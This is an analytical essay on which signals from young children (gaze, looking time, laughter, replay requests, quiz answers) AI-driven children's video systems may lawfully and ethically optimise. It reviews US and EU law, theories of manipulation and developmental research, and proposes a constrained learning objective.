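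**European Union.** The company needs a legal basis for the film of the child, most likely a parent's consent. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability covers the app only if the faster cutting distorts her behavior and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Given current research, that would be hard to show for a few extra minutes of cartoons. The ban on inferring emotions doesn't apply in a living room, and the platform rules don't apply either. The KIDS Act might not apply because, as Dreyer notes, it mostly borrows its definitions from existing EU law, which treats a video-sharing platform as a service without editorial responsibility for the videos. The Digital Fairness Act would cover the company, since it sells to consumers, but regulators would have to decide whether automatic pacing is an addictive feature or a manipulative interface.

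The company would be using a child's personal data to keep her watching, which is hard to reconcile with Britain's code. It could argue that faster scenes help her follow the story, but it would need evidence about comprehension, and the system as described collects none.

If the tablet instead estimated her gaze itself, deleted each picture at once, and sent nothing about her gaze off the device, the company would probably no longer be collecting her personal information under United States law, and most of its duties under COPPA would disappear. They would return if the tablet reported, along with a device number, that the fast version held her gaze for 40 seconds. In Europe the answer is less certain, because a regulator could hold the company responsible for deciding what the software does with her face, even though the company never sees the data. Whether the AI Act applies doesn't depend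 on where the calculation happens.

Keeping the data on the tablet improves privacy, and any company using a camera around children should do it. But the child still sees the same video, which speeds up each time she looks away. Keeping the data there also makes it harder for the company or anyone else to discover that the system has learned something harmful.

Suppose instead that a nursery in the EU uses the original app. The ban on inferring emotions in education may apply, and a large company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Commission's guidelines, "education institutions" is a broad category with no minimum age, so a nursery that follows an official early-years curriculum probably counts, though an informal childminder might not.

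Whether the ban applies then depends on what the app infers. Under the guidelines, software that tracks students' eyes during an online exam isn't banned if it only detects where they look, but a school may not use emotion recognition to infer its students' interest and attention. By that distinction, an app could record "eyes left of screen" but not "bored". Renaming the variable may not satisfy a regulator if the system still speeds up the story because it takes looking away to mean boredom. The robot bear that scored children's gaze as attention to the story would raise the same question in a European nursery.

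FTC guidance lets an American nursery school consent in place of the parents, but only for an educational purpose that benefits the school. With that consent, the company could use recordings of the children's gaze to run the lesson, but not to make a more gripping app for the home market.

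## Deciding which signals may be targets

A company that may lawfully record how long a child looks at a screen still has to decide whether to build a system that makes her look longer. It can put four questions to each signal:

1. Does the signal still track a benefit to the child when a system pushes it up?
2. Could the child notice what the system is doing, refuse it, or stop?
3. Is collecting the signal proportionate to what she gains from it?
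4. Can a parent or an outsider check the result?

A signal may be a target only if all four answers are yes. If collecting it is disproportionate, the company shouldn't collect it. If collecting it is acceptable but another answer is no, people can still use the signal as a diagnostic, or as a constraint if the limit protects the child even when the system would gain by getting around it.

Watch time, for example, can't be a target, because more of it doesn't reliably benefit the child. But it makes a good constraint, because a 20-minute maximum protects her sleep and play whatever the system shows. A tap on the right number of ducks does better on all four questions. The child taps on purpose, she can ignore the counting question if the story carries on anyway, the tap needs no camera, and her mother can count the ducks too. Whether more correct taps mean more learning depends on who writes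 the counting questions, since a system that writes its own can get more correct taps by making them easier, such as by always showing one duck.

### Influence on a judgment that is still forming

Philosophers often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If bypassing means skipping deliberation entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, the definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips. If it means any influence other than giving reasons, even dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation.

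Other definitions rely on secrecy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Secrecy is a useful test for an adult, who might object if she knew, but a poor one for a three-year-old, because almost everything an editor does is hidden from her. She doesn't know that the duck quacks to make her look up, and wouldn't understand if told. A test based on secrecy alone would therefore class *Sesame Street* as just as manipulative as the hatching horse.

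Two other accounts in the encyclopedia suit her better. Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. He included attention, which falls short when too much of it goes to something less relevant. Noggle was thinking of people making choices, but in a cartoon his standard still separates the quacking duck from the noisy goat on the far bank, even though the child doesn't know why either is there.

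Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator uses a method without caring whether it gives the other person a reason to do what he wants. A system rewarded whenever a child looks fits this description closely, because it gets the same reward whether the child is waiting for the three bears to come home or reacting to an explosion. Since carelessness doesn't require intent, a company can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody meant to mesmerize anyone.

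Still, adults have to influence children, often without giving them reasons. A father who makes airplane noises to get his son to eat peas isn't appealing to the boy's judgment, and few people would blame him. The encyclopedia similarly suggests that playing on an audience's emotions in a drama may not be wrong at all.

Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*, offer a way to distinguish the father from a company. They object to hypernudging, which means steering a person with data about her preferences and weaknesses and adjusting as she responds. Children are still acquiring the desires and values that will guide their later choices, so interfering now can compromise decisions they make 20 years later. Smith and de Villiers-Botha accept such interference only if it benefits the child or protects others, and only from someone who is responsible for the child's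 care and accountable for the result. The father meets both conditions, while a company that speeds up a cartoon to sell more advertising meets neither.

Their argument that hypernudging is powerful is weaker. They cite political campaigns, a Facebook experiment on users' moods and a talking doll, but concede in a note that one campaign's effect may be hard to determine. Nobody has shown that a personalized cartoon changes what a four-year-old will value at 24. But their point about who may steer a child doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because a stranger has no business trying to shape a child's tastes for his own profit, even if he fails.

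### What a parent can agree to

American privacy law relies heavily on parents' consent. Smith and de Villiers-Botha argue that this consent can't authorize everything. They grant, for the sake of argument, that an adult may give up some of her own autonomy in exchange for a free service. But a parent who makes the same exchange on a child's behalf must show that the child benefits, and they doubt that commercial hypernudging ever benefits a child enough.

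That rule would be too strict if it applied to everything parents do. Parents take toddlers around supermarkets, and they put on cartoons so that they can cook. Sweta Shah, who moderated the Brookings panel, said that screen time can give a parent 20 minutes to make dinner. Parents who use it this way have done nothing wrong, though dinner may be all the child gets out of it.

But a parent who turns on a cartoon while she makes dinner only commits her child to 20 minutes of viewing. If a system also learns from the child's face how to keep her watching, the child loses some of her ability to stop, and the parent can make dinner without that. A parent can reasonably agree to a recording, a time limit or a test session whose questions she has seen, but it is hard to see how she could agree on her child's behalf to make the child worse at stopping.

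Parents also can't always tell what they have agreed to. In The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, Allison Sims says she wouldn't know what to look out for in AI videos except in obvious cases. She had removed YouTube from the family's iPad after finding disturbing clips in her two-year-old's history.

Parents who like a video may be even worse judges of it. *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?* reports an experiment in which children aged 12 to 18 months watched a popular DVD at home several times a week for four weeks. They learned no more of its words than a control group did, and parents who liked the DVD tended to overestimate how much their children had learned. A company that cites parents' satisfaction as evidence should therefore also have someone outside the family test the children.

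### Pleasure without a lesson

The benefit to the child doesn't have to be learning. A four-year-old who spends ten minutes laughing at a pig in a hat benefits from enjoying herself, even if she learns nothing. Article 31 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognizes a child's right to rest, leisure and play, and it doesn't require the play to be educational. In *A plea for a child-orientated ethics of childhood*, Conrad (2025) critically examines what she calls the liberal standard view, which uses autonomy to distinguish children from adults. Such a view can make a child's experiences seem to matter only for what they add to the future adult.

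Pleasure and learning can also conflict. *The effects of repeated viewing on preschool children's attention to television* (Crawley, 1998) describes an experiment in which children aged four to nine watched a short story about an old woman either once or four times. The younger children understood the story less well than the older ones after one viewing, but equally well after four. Yet the children who had seen it only once enjoyed it more. However much data they have, someone still has to make a value judgment about how much enjoyment to give up for better understanding.

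### Four views of what a system may pursue

Smith and de Villiers-Botha come closest to rejecting all optimization on young children's behavior. They lean toward a "clean data slate," a ban on storing any data about children up to a certain age, with exceptions when a child clearly benefits and the right people are responsible. They wouldn't let a private company nudge a depressed child toward help, even if the company's data revealed the depression.

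A complete ban would also rule out some good teaching. If a child taps four when there are three ducks and the video counts them again, the video is using her behavior in a way that helps her. Researchers call such a reply contingent because it depends on what she has just done. Supporters of a ban can answer that producers could still test videos with families who have agreed to take part, and that there is little evidence so far that automatic adjustment helps preschoolers. This answer is convincing for signals that a child gives off without meaning to, such as glances and heartbeats, but less so for a tap, because she tapped to get a response.

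Another view is that generative media may optimize only for learning. David Lowenstein, the former PBS Kids executive, argued at Brookings that companies rewarded for developmental impact will optimize for that instead of engagement. The danger is that a system will favor whatever learning is easiest to test, which at this age means letters, numbers and colors, and could turn bedtime stories into quizzes. Lowenstein's own measures of success are broader, including whether a child grows more curious and asks more questions. Those are better aims, but a tablet can't measure curiosity in a few seconds, so an automatic system would probably still favor the letters. Rewarding learning suits a program meant to teach something specific, but not a lullaby.

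Lowenstein doesn't fully hold that view, because he also insists that a program nobody wants to watch has no impact. Edward Palmer's distractor test at *Sesame Street* relied on much the same belief. Both are right that a lesson needs viewers, but that doesn't mean more attention is always better once children are attentive enough to learn.

Producers can make a stronger argument from competition. A child watching a gentle lesson on YouTube can swipe to a video of an exploding ice cream cone, and Radesky warned the Brookings audience that low-quality videos crowd better ones out of the feed. If lessons don't compete for attention, children will watch the other videos instead. This is a good reason for writers to make lessons funny and check that children like them, but not for handing that work to an automatic system, which might add the same kind of explosions to the lessons. The crowding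 happens in the recommendation feed, so the company that runs the feed is better placed to fix it.

On the last view, enjoyment needs no educational justification. Article 31 supports this, but companies can abuse it by offering long sessions as proof that children are enjoying themselves, when a child may keep watching without enjoying it. A better sign of enjoyment is what a child does when she is free to do something else. She might choose the video with her blocks in reach, or pretend to be the pig the next morning. If the half hour is for her pleasure, she should also be able to leave when it stops being pleasant. Child Rights by Design, a guide for designers, says that some techniques for increasing engagement are harmless, but that they become exploitative when commercial interests come before the child's best interests, for instance when a product undermines her choice to leave.

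### The verdicts

The table gives a verdict on each signal. A firm verdict is one that people holding any of the four views could accept. "Values" means the verdict depends on which view is right, and "evidence" means a good experiment could change it. Test sessions involve families who have agreed to take part and know what the researchers record.

| Signal | Verdict | Main reason | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
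| Answers about the content | Possible target | Deliberate, and easy for others to check | Values; also depends on who writes the questions |
| Using something from the video with real objects | Possible target, in test sessions | Closest to a lasting benefit | Values |
| Watch time | Constraint (a maximum) | Long viewing displaces sleep and play | Firm |
| Stopping at the planned end | Constraint (a minimum rate) | Protects her choice to leave | Fairly firm |
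| Look-aways that slow or end a session | Constraint, on the device only | Could help her stop, but needs a camera | Evidence |
| Looking time | Diagnostic | Can rise without any benefit | Firm |
| Gaze at the relevant object | Diagnostic, in test sessions | Steering her gaze may not teach her | Evidence |
| Laughter | Diagnostic, in test sessions | Real pleasure, but needs a microphone | Values |
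| Requests to replay | Diagnostic | Granting them may help; rewarding them may not | Values and evidence |
| Accepting autoplay | Not collected | Records no choice | Firm |
| Pupils, blinking, heart rate, facial expression | Not collected | Intrusive and hard to interpret | Firm for ordinary viewing at home |
| Talk in the room | Not collected | Records the whole household | Firm |

People who oppose any optimization would reject both possible targets, at least when a private company does the optimizing. People who hold the other three views could accept both in a program designed to teach.

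Proportionality depends on a signal's purpose as well as what it reveals. Filming a child's eyes throughout a cartoon is hard to justify, since she could watch the cartoon without the camera. But if a child can't use her hands, an eye tracker may let her answer questions by deliberately looking at a picture, so collecting her gaze for that purpose is easy to defend.

### Looking time

How much children look at the screen is a plausible target, because preschoolers look less at programs they can't follow. But a system could also increase looking by adding moving backgrounds, without making the program easier to follow.

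Research on repeated viewing adds another reason for doubt. Crawley showed 36 children aged three to five the same episode of *Blue's Clues* once a day for five days. In the show, a man and his animated puppy ask viewers to help them solve puzzles. The three- and four-year-olds looked about as much on the last day as on the first, while the five-year-olds looked about three percentage points less each day. (A later account, in *Attentional Inertia in Children's Extended Looking at Television* (2018), describes the drop as slight and limited to five-year-old boys.)

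*The Effect of Repetition on Imitation from Television during Infancy* (Barr, Muentener and colleagues, 2007) reports that children of all three ages understood the episode better after repeated viewing. Their looking, however, stayed level or fell. A system rewarded for how much children looked would have had no incentive to show the episode again, and with some five-year-olds it would have had an incentive to replace it.

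A company could set a minimum for looking time instead of maximizing it, but a generator would meet the minimum in whatever way was easiest, such as adding sparkles. It is safer for a person to see where many children look away and work out why. The case against targeting looking time is firm because even people who consider attention a legitimate aim need only enough of it for the lesson to work. Radesky, who calls children's attention an important resource, told the panel that "you can't just mine it for ad dollars."

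### Laughter

Most attention signals are proxies for something good, but a child's laughter is often part of the good itself. If enjoyment is good in itself, laughter seems like an ideal target. Comedians have tried to get more of it for centuries, and people generally accept this.

A comedian performs the same act for the whole room, in front of the parents, and a bored child can wander off. A system that recorded a child's laughter at home would need a microphone in the living room, and it could learn which noises startle the child into giggling and use them until the child was too wound up to sleep.

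Children laugh for different reasons. Over the five days of watching *Blue's Clues*, the children talked to the television, pointed and laughed much more. A child who laughs on the fifth day may be laughing because she knows the joke is coming, and probably not because it surprises her. A system trained on first-time laughs would never learn to provide that pleasure.

Writers can therefore use laughter in test sessions to see which jokes work. For a comedy, a company might also optimize for laughter in those sessions, with limits on how loud or frightening the show can be. Someone who thinks that optimization should serve only learning would disagree, and no experiment will settle that dispute. The case against recording laughter at home is stronger because it doesn't depend on how valuable laughter is.

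### Requests to replay

Small children love repetition. In a 1997 American survey that Crawley cites, 69 percent of children aged two to four "almost always" watched their videos repeatedly. Several experiments suggest that children keep thinking when they rewatch a video.

Barr and colleagues tested 108 infants aged 15, 18 and 21 months. Some watched an experimenter assemble and shake a rattle and put together a toy animal, three times each, in person. Others saw the same actions six times on video, and a third group saw no demonstration. A day later, the infants got the objects to play with, and the video group copied as much as the live group. In earlier studies, infants had copied less from video than from live demonstrations when both were shown the same number of times. This experiment had no group that saw the video only three times, so the evidence that doubling helped comes from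 comparison with those studies. The live and video groups both watched about 95 percent of the demonstration, so differences in looking can't explain the result.

The table puts this experiment beside others on repetition.

| Children | What they watched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 21 months | Actions with toys, six times on video | Copied as much as after three live demonstrations |
| 12 to 18 months | A baby DVD, several times a week for four weeks | No more words learned than in the control group |
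| Four years | A *Sesame Street* game show, three times in three weeks | Remembered more about how to play |
| Three to five years | *Blue's Clues*, five days in a row | Better understanding |
| Five and seven years | A child returning a present, three times in a row | Younger children caught up on the easier questions |

Repetition seems to help when a video contains something the child can grasp with more practice, but it didn't make the DVD effective. *Reducing harm and promoting positive media use strategies*, a review of research on preschoolers, concludes that videos such as *Baby Einstein* help toddlers only when they watch repeatedly and their parents comment on what they see.

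A child who asks for the same story may also be working on a particular problem. Crawley describes a study of a four-year-old whose father read her *The Tale of Peter Rabbit*. During the first three readings, she struggled to understand how the rabbit had lost his shoes, and they discussed it more deeply each time. By the fourth reading she was satisfied and didn't bring it up again. A recommendation system that marked the book as finished after one reading would have moved her on too soon.

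All this supports granting a child's request for a replay, within the session's time limit, but not rewarding a generator for the number of requests. A generator rewarded this way could learn to make every clip very short, or to end a counting song at nine so that children keep asking for it in the hope of hearing ten.

A system rewarded for new viewing may instead answer "again!" with a new variation. A child who wants to know about the shoes needs to see the same rabbit lose them again. These experiments repeated the same material, so they provide no evidence that variations work as well.

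Producers can use replay requests as a diagnostic by checking whether children who asked for a video again understood it better afterward. People who value enjoyment for its own sake might also let these requests guide what a service makes. There is too little evidence to show whether this would lead to more videos worth repeating or more that prompt replays by leaving something unfinished, such as a counting song that stops at nine.

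### Gaze at the relevant object

A system that draws a child's eyes to the duck as the narrator counts it directs her attention to what matters, so by Noggle's standard it isn't manipulating her. Gaze at the relevant object is therefore a much better candidate target than total looking time.

There isn't enough evidence to make gaze a target, because looking at the right object may result from understanding rather than cause it. To find out, researchers would have to steer the gaze of some children and not others, then test them all. If the steered children learned more across several lessons, gaze could become a target in test sessions, where researchers can confirm that the learning continues.

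Somebody also has to decide which object is relevant. This is easy in a counting lesson but harder in a story. During a picnic scene, a girl may ignore the sandwiches and follow a ladybug across the blanket, and an adult would have to be very sure that the sandwiches matter more to call her wrong. At home, the system would also need to film her eyes continuously, and a better-placed sound effect doesn't justify that.

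### Look-aways that slow or end a session

A company could build a camera-based system that slows the story when a child looks away for a while and ends it early if she keeps looking away. The usual worry about cameras is that the system will do the opposite and add noise when a child looks away. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told the Brookings panel that young children need natural stopping points to disengage, and ending the story early could provide one when the child's interest is already fading.

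This use has a moral advantage over the others because it makes it easier for a child to stop watching. It would need a rule that when the child looks away, the video may become slower, quieter or shorter, but never faster, louder or longer. An outsider could test compliance by turning a doll's face away from the camera and seeing how the video changes.

It is difficult to choose how long a system should wait before pausing when a child looks away. Preschoolers with toys normally look away for nearly half of a program, for about 11 seconds at a time on average, and they may be listening throughout. A system that paused after five seconds would keep interrupting children who were following the story. The silence might also make them look up, so a feature meant to let them leave would draw them back to the screen. The system would also cut sessions short more often for children with attention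 deficit hyperactivity disorder, and for autistic children who listen with their backs to the screen.

No published trial appears to have tested this with young children, so the verdict is provisional. If a company tries it, the camera's readings should stay on the tablet and be deleted immediately, and parents should be able to turn the feature off without losing the videos. A story that ends when the family planned, with nothing starting after it, would give the child a stopping point without filming her.

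## Writing and testing a better objective

The verdicts leave two possible targets, which are children's answers about the content and their use of what they saw in the video with real objects. An objective for a teaching video can reward both and use some of the other signals to set limits.

### The formula

For a lesson with a stated goal, such as counting to five, a company could set its generator this task:

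maximize *wC* + (1 − *w*)*T*

subject to *L* ≥ *L*₀, *D* ≤ *D*₀, *P* ≤ *P*₀, *N* ≤ *N*₀, *M* ≤ *M*₀ and *S* ≥ *S*₀

The letters with a zero are limits that people choose in advance.

| Term | Meaning | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Comprehension: share of questions that viewers answer correctly, minus the share that similar children get right without the video | |
| *T* | Transfer: the same difference on tasks with real objects or in a new situation | |
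| *w* | Weight given to comprehension, from 0 to 1 | |
| *L* | Share of the video that children spend looking at the screen, in test sessions with toys in the room | At least 40% |
| *D* | Length of a session | At most 20 minutes |
| *P* | Pace, in cuts per minute | At most 10 |
| *N* | Loudness of the loudest moment compared with the narrator's voice | At most 6 decibels above it |
| *M* | Motion, as the average change from one frame to the next | No more than in a program the company trusts |
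| *S* | Share of sessions in which the child stops calmly at the planned end | At least 80% |

The example limits are only illustrations, since no experiment has established the right values.

Subtracting what children already know avoids rewarding the generator for it. If 90 percent of four-year-olds can count two ducks before watching a video about two ducks, the video can score at most 10 points, even if every child answers correctly afterward.

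The weight *w* can change which video the company picks. Suppose version A raises comprehension by 50 points and transfer by 10, while version B raises them by 40 and 30. With *w* at 1, the company picks A. With *w* at 0.5, A scores 30 and B scores 35, so the company picks B, which does more to help children use what they learned away from the screen.

The minimum for looking needs safeguards, because a generator can meet it by adding effects such as sparkles. The caps on pace, loudness and motion rule out the easiest ways of doing that. This alone justifies the caps, even though the evidence that fast cutting harms children is weak. The minimum should also be low enough that a decent lesson meets it easily. If a video falls short, a person should find out why before the generator tries again.

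Test scores from children will always be scarce. ByteDance collected a million pairs of ads in a month, while a company that tests preschoolers may get a few hundred scores. Those are too few to train a large video model directly, but enough to choose among a few versions of a lesson or adjust a few settings, such as how long a character waits for an answer.

### How high the looking floor can go

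In the clarity and salience model, a generator rewarded for learning, with no looking floor, makes the clearest possible video, which children watch for 65 percent of its length. A floor of 60 percent therefore changes nothing, and learning stays at 0.80.

With a floor of 0.70, the clearest video no longer qualifies. The generator has to trade clarity for salience until

0.40 + 0.25*c* + 0.35(1 − *c*) = 0.70

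which gives *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5. Learning is then 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.40.

| Looking floor | Clarity | Salience | Looking | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Above 0.65, each extra point of looking reduces learning by eight points. An executive who raised the floor from 0.60 to 0.70, thinking it a modest improvement, would halve what children learn.

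Limits can also conflict. If the company caps salience at 0.3, looking can't exceed 0.68, so no video can meet a floor of 0.70. The company should decide in advance to relax the floor when this happens, since the cap is there to protect the child.

Real companies won't know these equations, but they can have people make a clear, plain version of the lesson, measure how much children look at it, and set the floor somewhat below that amount.

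### When the aim is enjoyment

A video meant to entertain, such as one about a pig in a hat, doesn't need a counting test. For these videos, the company can replace *wC* + (1 − *w*)*T* with *E*, the enjoyment that the child and her parent report, and keep all the limits.

Asking a small child how much she liked something yields little information. If nearly everything gets the top score, the ratings can't be used to improve a generator. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, children rated how much they liked a robot's story from 1 to 5, and the median was 5. The median was also 5 for how much they liked the robot.

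Asking children to choose works better. Children in that study were also asked whether they would rather play again with the robot or with a toucan puppet. A company could show a child two short videos, one new and one old, then hold up a picture from each and ask which she wants to see again. If the videos are equally fun, about half the children should pick the new one.

Parents can report what happened later, such as whether the child acted out the story or brought it up at dinner. Asking about this is better than asking whether the parent was satisfied, because a parent may be satisfied mainly with the quiet. The company could then use the lower of the two scores as *E*, so that a parent's high score can't offset a child's low one.

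The company should also state which objective applies before it starts testing. Otherwise it could relabel a counting video as entertainment after children fail to learn to count from it.

### Getting a lesson off the screen

Including transfer makes the objective much harder to satisfy, especially for toddlers. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 comparisons between video and face-to-face teaching from 59 reports on children from birth to age six. Children learned about half a standard deviation less from video, a gap researchers call the video deficit. A public dataset of the same comparisons, *Video deficit*, includes 3,004 participants.

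Education Week (2020) translates the figure into percentiles. If children who learned from video scored at the 50th percentile on a test, children who learned in person would score at the 69th. The deficit was about half as large in children over three. It was largest in experiments where a child had to find a hidden object. Strouse and Samson warn that problems with study quality, and journals' preference for striking results, may have exaggerated the average deficit.

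Toddlers have this difficulty with touchscreens as well as television. *They can interact, but can they learn?* (2015) found that those who learned something on a touchscreen did worse with the real object, and those who learned with the real object did worse on the screen. This transfer deficit was larger in younger children but persisted through age three.

The paper attributes the deficit to young children's inflexible memory. A toddler remembers an action together with details of where she learned it, such as the flat picture and the feel of the glass, and has trouble recalling it when those details change. Five years earlier, *Transfer of learning between 2D and 3D sources during infancy* (2010) had concluded that no coherent theory yet accounted for the deficit. Inflexible memory is probably only part of the explanation.

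A quiz on the tablet can't detect this problem, because the child takes it on the same screen that taught her. She may tap the right picture of a spoon and still fail to count the spoons on the table. For children under three in particular, *T* has to be measured with real objects. If every version of a lesson leaves *T* near zero, the company should consider whether video is the right way to teach that lesson at that age.

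### A person on the screen who responds

Recorded video can't respond to what a child says or does. The best-known experiment on this is *Skype Me!*, which Sarah Roseberry and colleagues published in 2014. According to Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds*, three dozen two-year-olds had lessons in new verbs from a teacher in the room, a teacher on video chat, or a recording of the teacher instructing another child.

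*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the method in more detail. The study used four made-up verbs, including "meeping" for a way of turning a toy. In the live and video-chat groups, the teacher first played with the child and used the child's name. For the test, the children saw two clips side by side, only one of which showed the action, and heard "Where is meeping?" The researchers recorded where the children looked and pointed. Children learned the verbs from the teacher in the room and on video chat, but not from the recording.

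This test took place on a screen, so it didn't measure transfer to real objects. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) set a harder task for 176 toddlers aged about two or two and a half. A speaker put one unfamiliar object in a bucket, where the child couldn't see it, and another in a clear bin. She looked into the bucket and said "I see a modi!" The toddler then had to pick out the modi from two real objects four times, so a child who guessed would average two correct picks.

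| Speaker | Right out of 4, at 24 months | Right out of 4, at 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64* | 3.09* |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95* |
| On video, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On video, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

\* Reliably better than guessing.

Neither age group reliably learned the word from video, even when the speaker used the child's name and waited for her attention. They were certainly watching. On average, each group looked at the demonstration for between 82 and 98 percent of the time, and toddlers who looked more didn't pick the right object significantly more often. (With nearly everyone looking nearly all the time, a link would have been hard to find.)

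The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. Roseberry's teacher said each verb 12 times and played with the children first, while Troseth's speaker said "modi" only four times and had no such warm-up on screen. Troseth's team also collected its data before internet video chat was common, so the toddlers may have found it puzzling that a person on a screen knew their names.

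Troseth and colleagues describe two other experiments that suggest what might help. In one, two-year-olds talked and played games with a woman on live video for five minutes. They then followed her directions to find a hidden toy about as well as children who heard the directions in person. In the other, more toddlers learned a word when a parent pointed out that the objects on television matched those in the room. A generated show could prompt a parent to do this, for example by asking the parent to put three spoons on the table.

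### Preschoolers and scripted pauses

By age four, a real reply may matter less. Gaudreau, King and colleagues randomly assigned 58 four-year-olds to hear a story in person, over video chat, or from a recording (*Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading*, 2020). The reader asked the same ten questions each time, and in the recording she paused as if waiting for an answer. The three groups did equally well on six measures of comprehension and vocabulary, and better than children who had never heard the story.

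Each group had only about 20 children, so the experiment could easily have missed any difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. The children did answer the reader more often when she could hear them.

A larger experiment found a small advantage for replies based on what the child said. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues worked with PBS Kids on two 11-minute episodes of *Elinor Wonders Why*, a cartoon about a curious rabbit. They randomly assigned 246 children at a school in the western United States to one of three versions. In the first, Elinor asked about ten questions per episode, and software recognized the child's speech, sorted the answer into one of several categories, and played a suitable reply. In the second, Elinor asked the same questions, paused, and gave a generic response. The third was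 the ordinary broadcast.

The Conversation gives an example from another episode, in which ketchup won't come out of a bottle. Elinor asks why, and many children just say "It's stuck." She then asks whether the ketchup is too goopy or too runny.

After each episode, the children answered questions that were different from Elinor's. Some tested what they remembered and others tested transfer to new situations.

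| Version | Average score out of 45 | Compared with the broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Elinor replies to the child | 28.41 | +0.32 standard deviations |
| Elinor pauses, then says something generic | 26.87 | +0.17 |
| Broadcast | 25.06 | |

The comparisons in the last column adjust for age, language and earlier science knowledge. About half the gain came from asking questions at all, which needs no AI. Elinor's real replies added another 0.16 standard deviations over the scripted ones. That extra gain is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06) when Xu and colleagues included four children with very low scores whom they had left out of the main analysis. On the transfer questions alone, children who got real replies beat the broadcast group by 0.36 standard deviations, but their lead over the scripted group could have been due to chance.

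The children were aged about three and a half to seven and a half, averaging 6.2, so many were older than the viewers considered here. The researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on age. They tested the children at school right after viewing, with an adult in the corner of the room. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Enhanced Interactive STEM Media* describes a home trial with about 200 children aged four to eight, which should be a better guide to ordinary viewing.

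Xu and colleagues also found that when Elinor replied to what children said, those who answered her more often learned more (a correlation of 0.53). When her replies were generic, the correlation was weak and not significant (0.19). Both groups were about equally willing to answer her first question, but as the episode went on, children who got real replies became more likely to answer and the others slightly less likely. A company with a scripted show therefore shouldn't treat silence as a failure to learn, because the child may just have noticed that nobody is listening.

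### Software that scores the lesson

Since tests with children take weeks, companies will want software that estimates what a video teaches. *Quantifying the Academic Quality of Children's Videos using Machine Comprehension* (Kumar, T. and Khudabukhsh, 2023) uses a language model as a stand-in for the child. The system turns a video into text by combining a transcript of the speech with captions of one frame per minute. The model reads this text and answers questions from middle-school science textbooks. The more questions it answers correctly, the higher the video's academic quality score.

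The researchers first tested the model on 653 human-written questions about roughly 100 children's videos, and it answered 79 percent correctly. They then collected 85,976 videos from the top 100 channels made for children. With the best setup, the model answered 78 percent of the textbook questions correctly using these videos, compared with 33 percent using random text. ISB's *The New Way to Measure What Children Learn on YouTube Kids* (2026) reports that many videos with high view counts had low academic value.

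The score measures whether a video contains facts that a reader that already understands English could pick up, not whether a child would learn them. One of the questions about the videos was "What is at the center of an atom?" An adult reading an encyclopedia aloud would score very well, and a song about five ducks would score badly. The software also can't detect fast cutting, because it uses only one frame per minute. A generator rewarded for this score would pack as many facts as possible into the narration.

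SRI, an American research institute, has built a tool closer to what young children need. SRI's *YouTube's ABCs and 123s* (2024) sets out five indicators of a good early learning video, which the researchers chose by reviewing earlier studies, consulting experts and testing candidates on real videos. SRI's *Can AI help kids learn more from online videos?* describes APPROVE, a model trained on nearly 1,200 videos labeled by people. APPROVE detects preschool and kindergarten literacy and math, as well as good teaching, such as asking a question and waiting for the reply. Its accuracy is 92 percent for early math, up to 95 percent for signs of good teaching, and 85 percent for fast pace.

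These percentages measure agreement with adults' labels, so they don't show that children learn more from the videos APPROVE favors. The tool could still help a company screen videos before a test or notice that its generator is changing. Using its score as a target would be risky. A generator that makes a hundred versions and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick videos the tool overrates, such as one where a character asks a question and waits, but the question has nothing to do with the lesson.

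### Videos generated from a teaching plan

Two systems from 2026 have the generator write a lesson plan before it makes a video. *From Content Generation to Learning Support* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PIVOT, which makes videos about mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science. PIVOT first writes down the goal, what the learner should already know, the steps of the explanation, an example and some questions. It then writes code for the animation and checks the result for errors and clutter. If a learner gets a question wrong, it makes a new video that contrasts her answer with the correct one.

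PIVOT's quizzes can't reuse the examples, equations or numbers in the video, so a learner can't pass just by remembering them. This rule is worth copying. For a preschooler, if the video used ducks, the test would use different objects, such as spoons.

An AI judge gave PIVOT's pictures 7.58 out of 10 for layout and richness, compared with 6.62 and 6.20 for two other systems. High-school and university instructors also rated the videos. One PIVOT lesson explains how a computer sorts a list, which is much more advanced than a counting lesson for young children.

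*CourseBlueprint* (Islam, Manik and Wang, 2026) describes a system built around an undergraduate course on biomedical imaging. Its narration follows a fixed template for each idea. It raises a question, recalls the previous idea, explains the new one, often adds an analogy, and ends with a hook to the next idea. When the researchers removed this template, the engagement score from an AI judge fell from 5.00 to 1.20. The drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the judge's criteria were much the same as the template's requirements.

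The hook is also a poor fit for a three-year-old. It may keep a student going through a lecture, but a preschool video that ends every idea with a teaser for the next makes it harder for the child to stop watching.

| System | Intended for | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Reading model (Kumar and colleagues) | Scoring videos on YouTube Kids | Questions written by adults |
| APPROVE (SRI) | Scoring preschool and kindergarten videos | Adults' labels |
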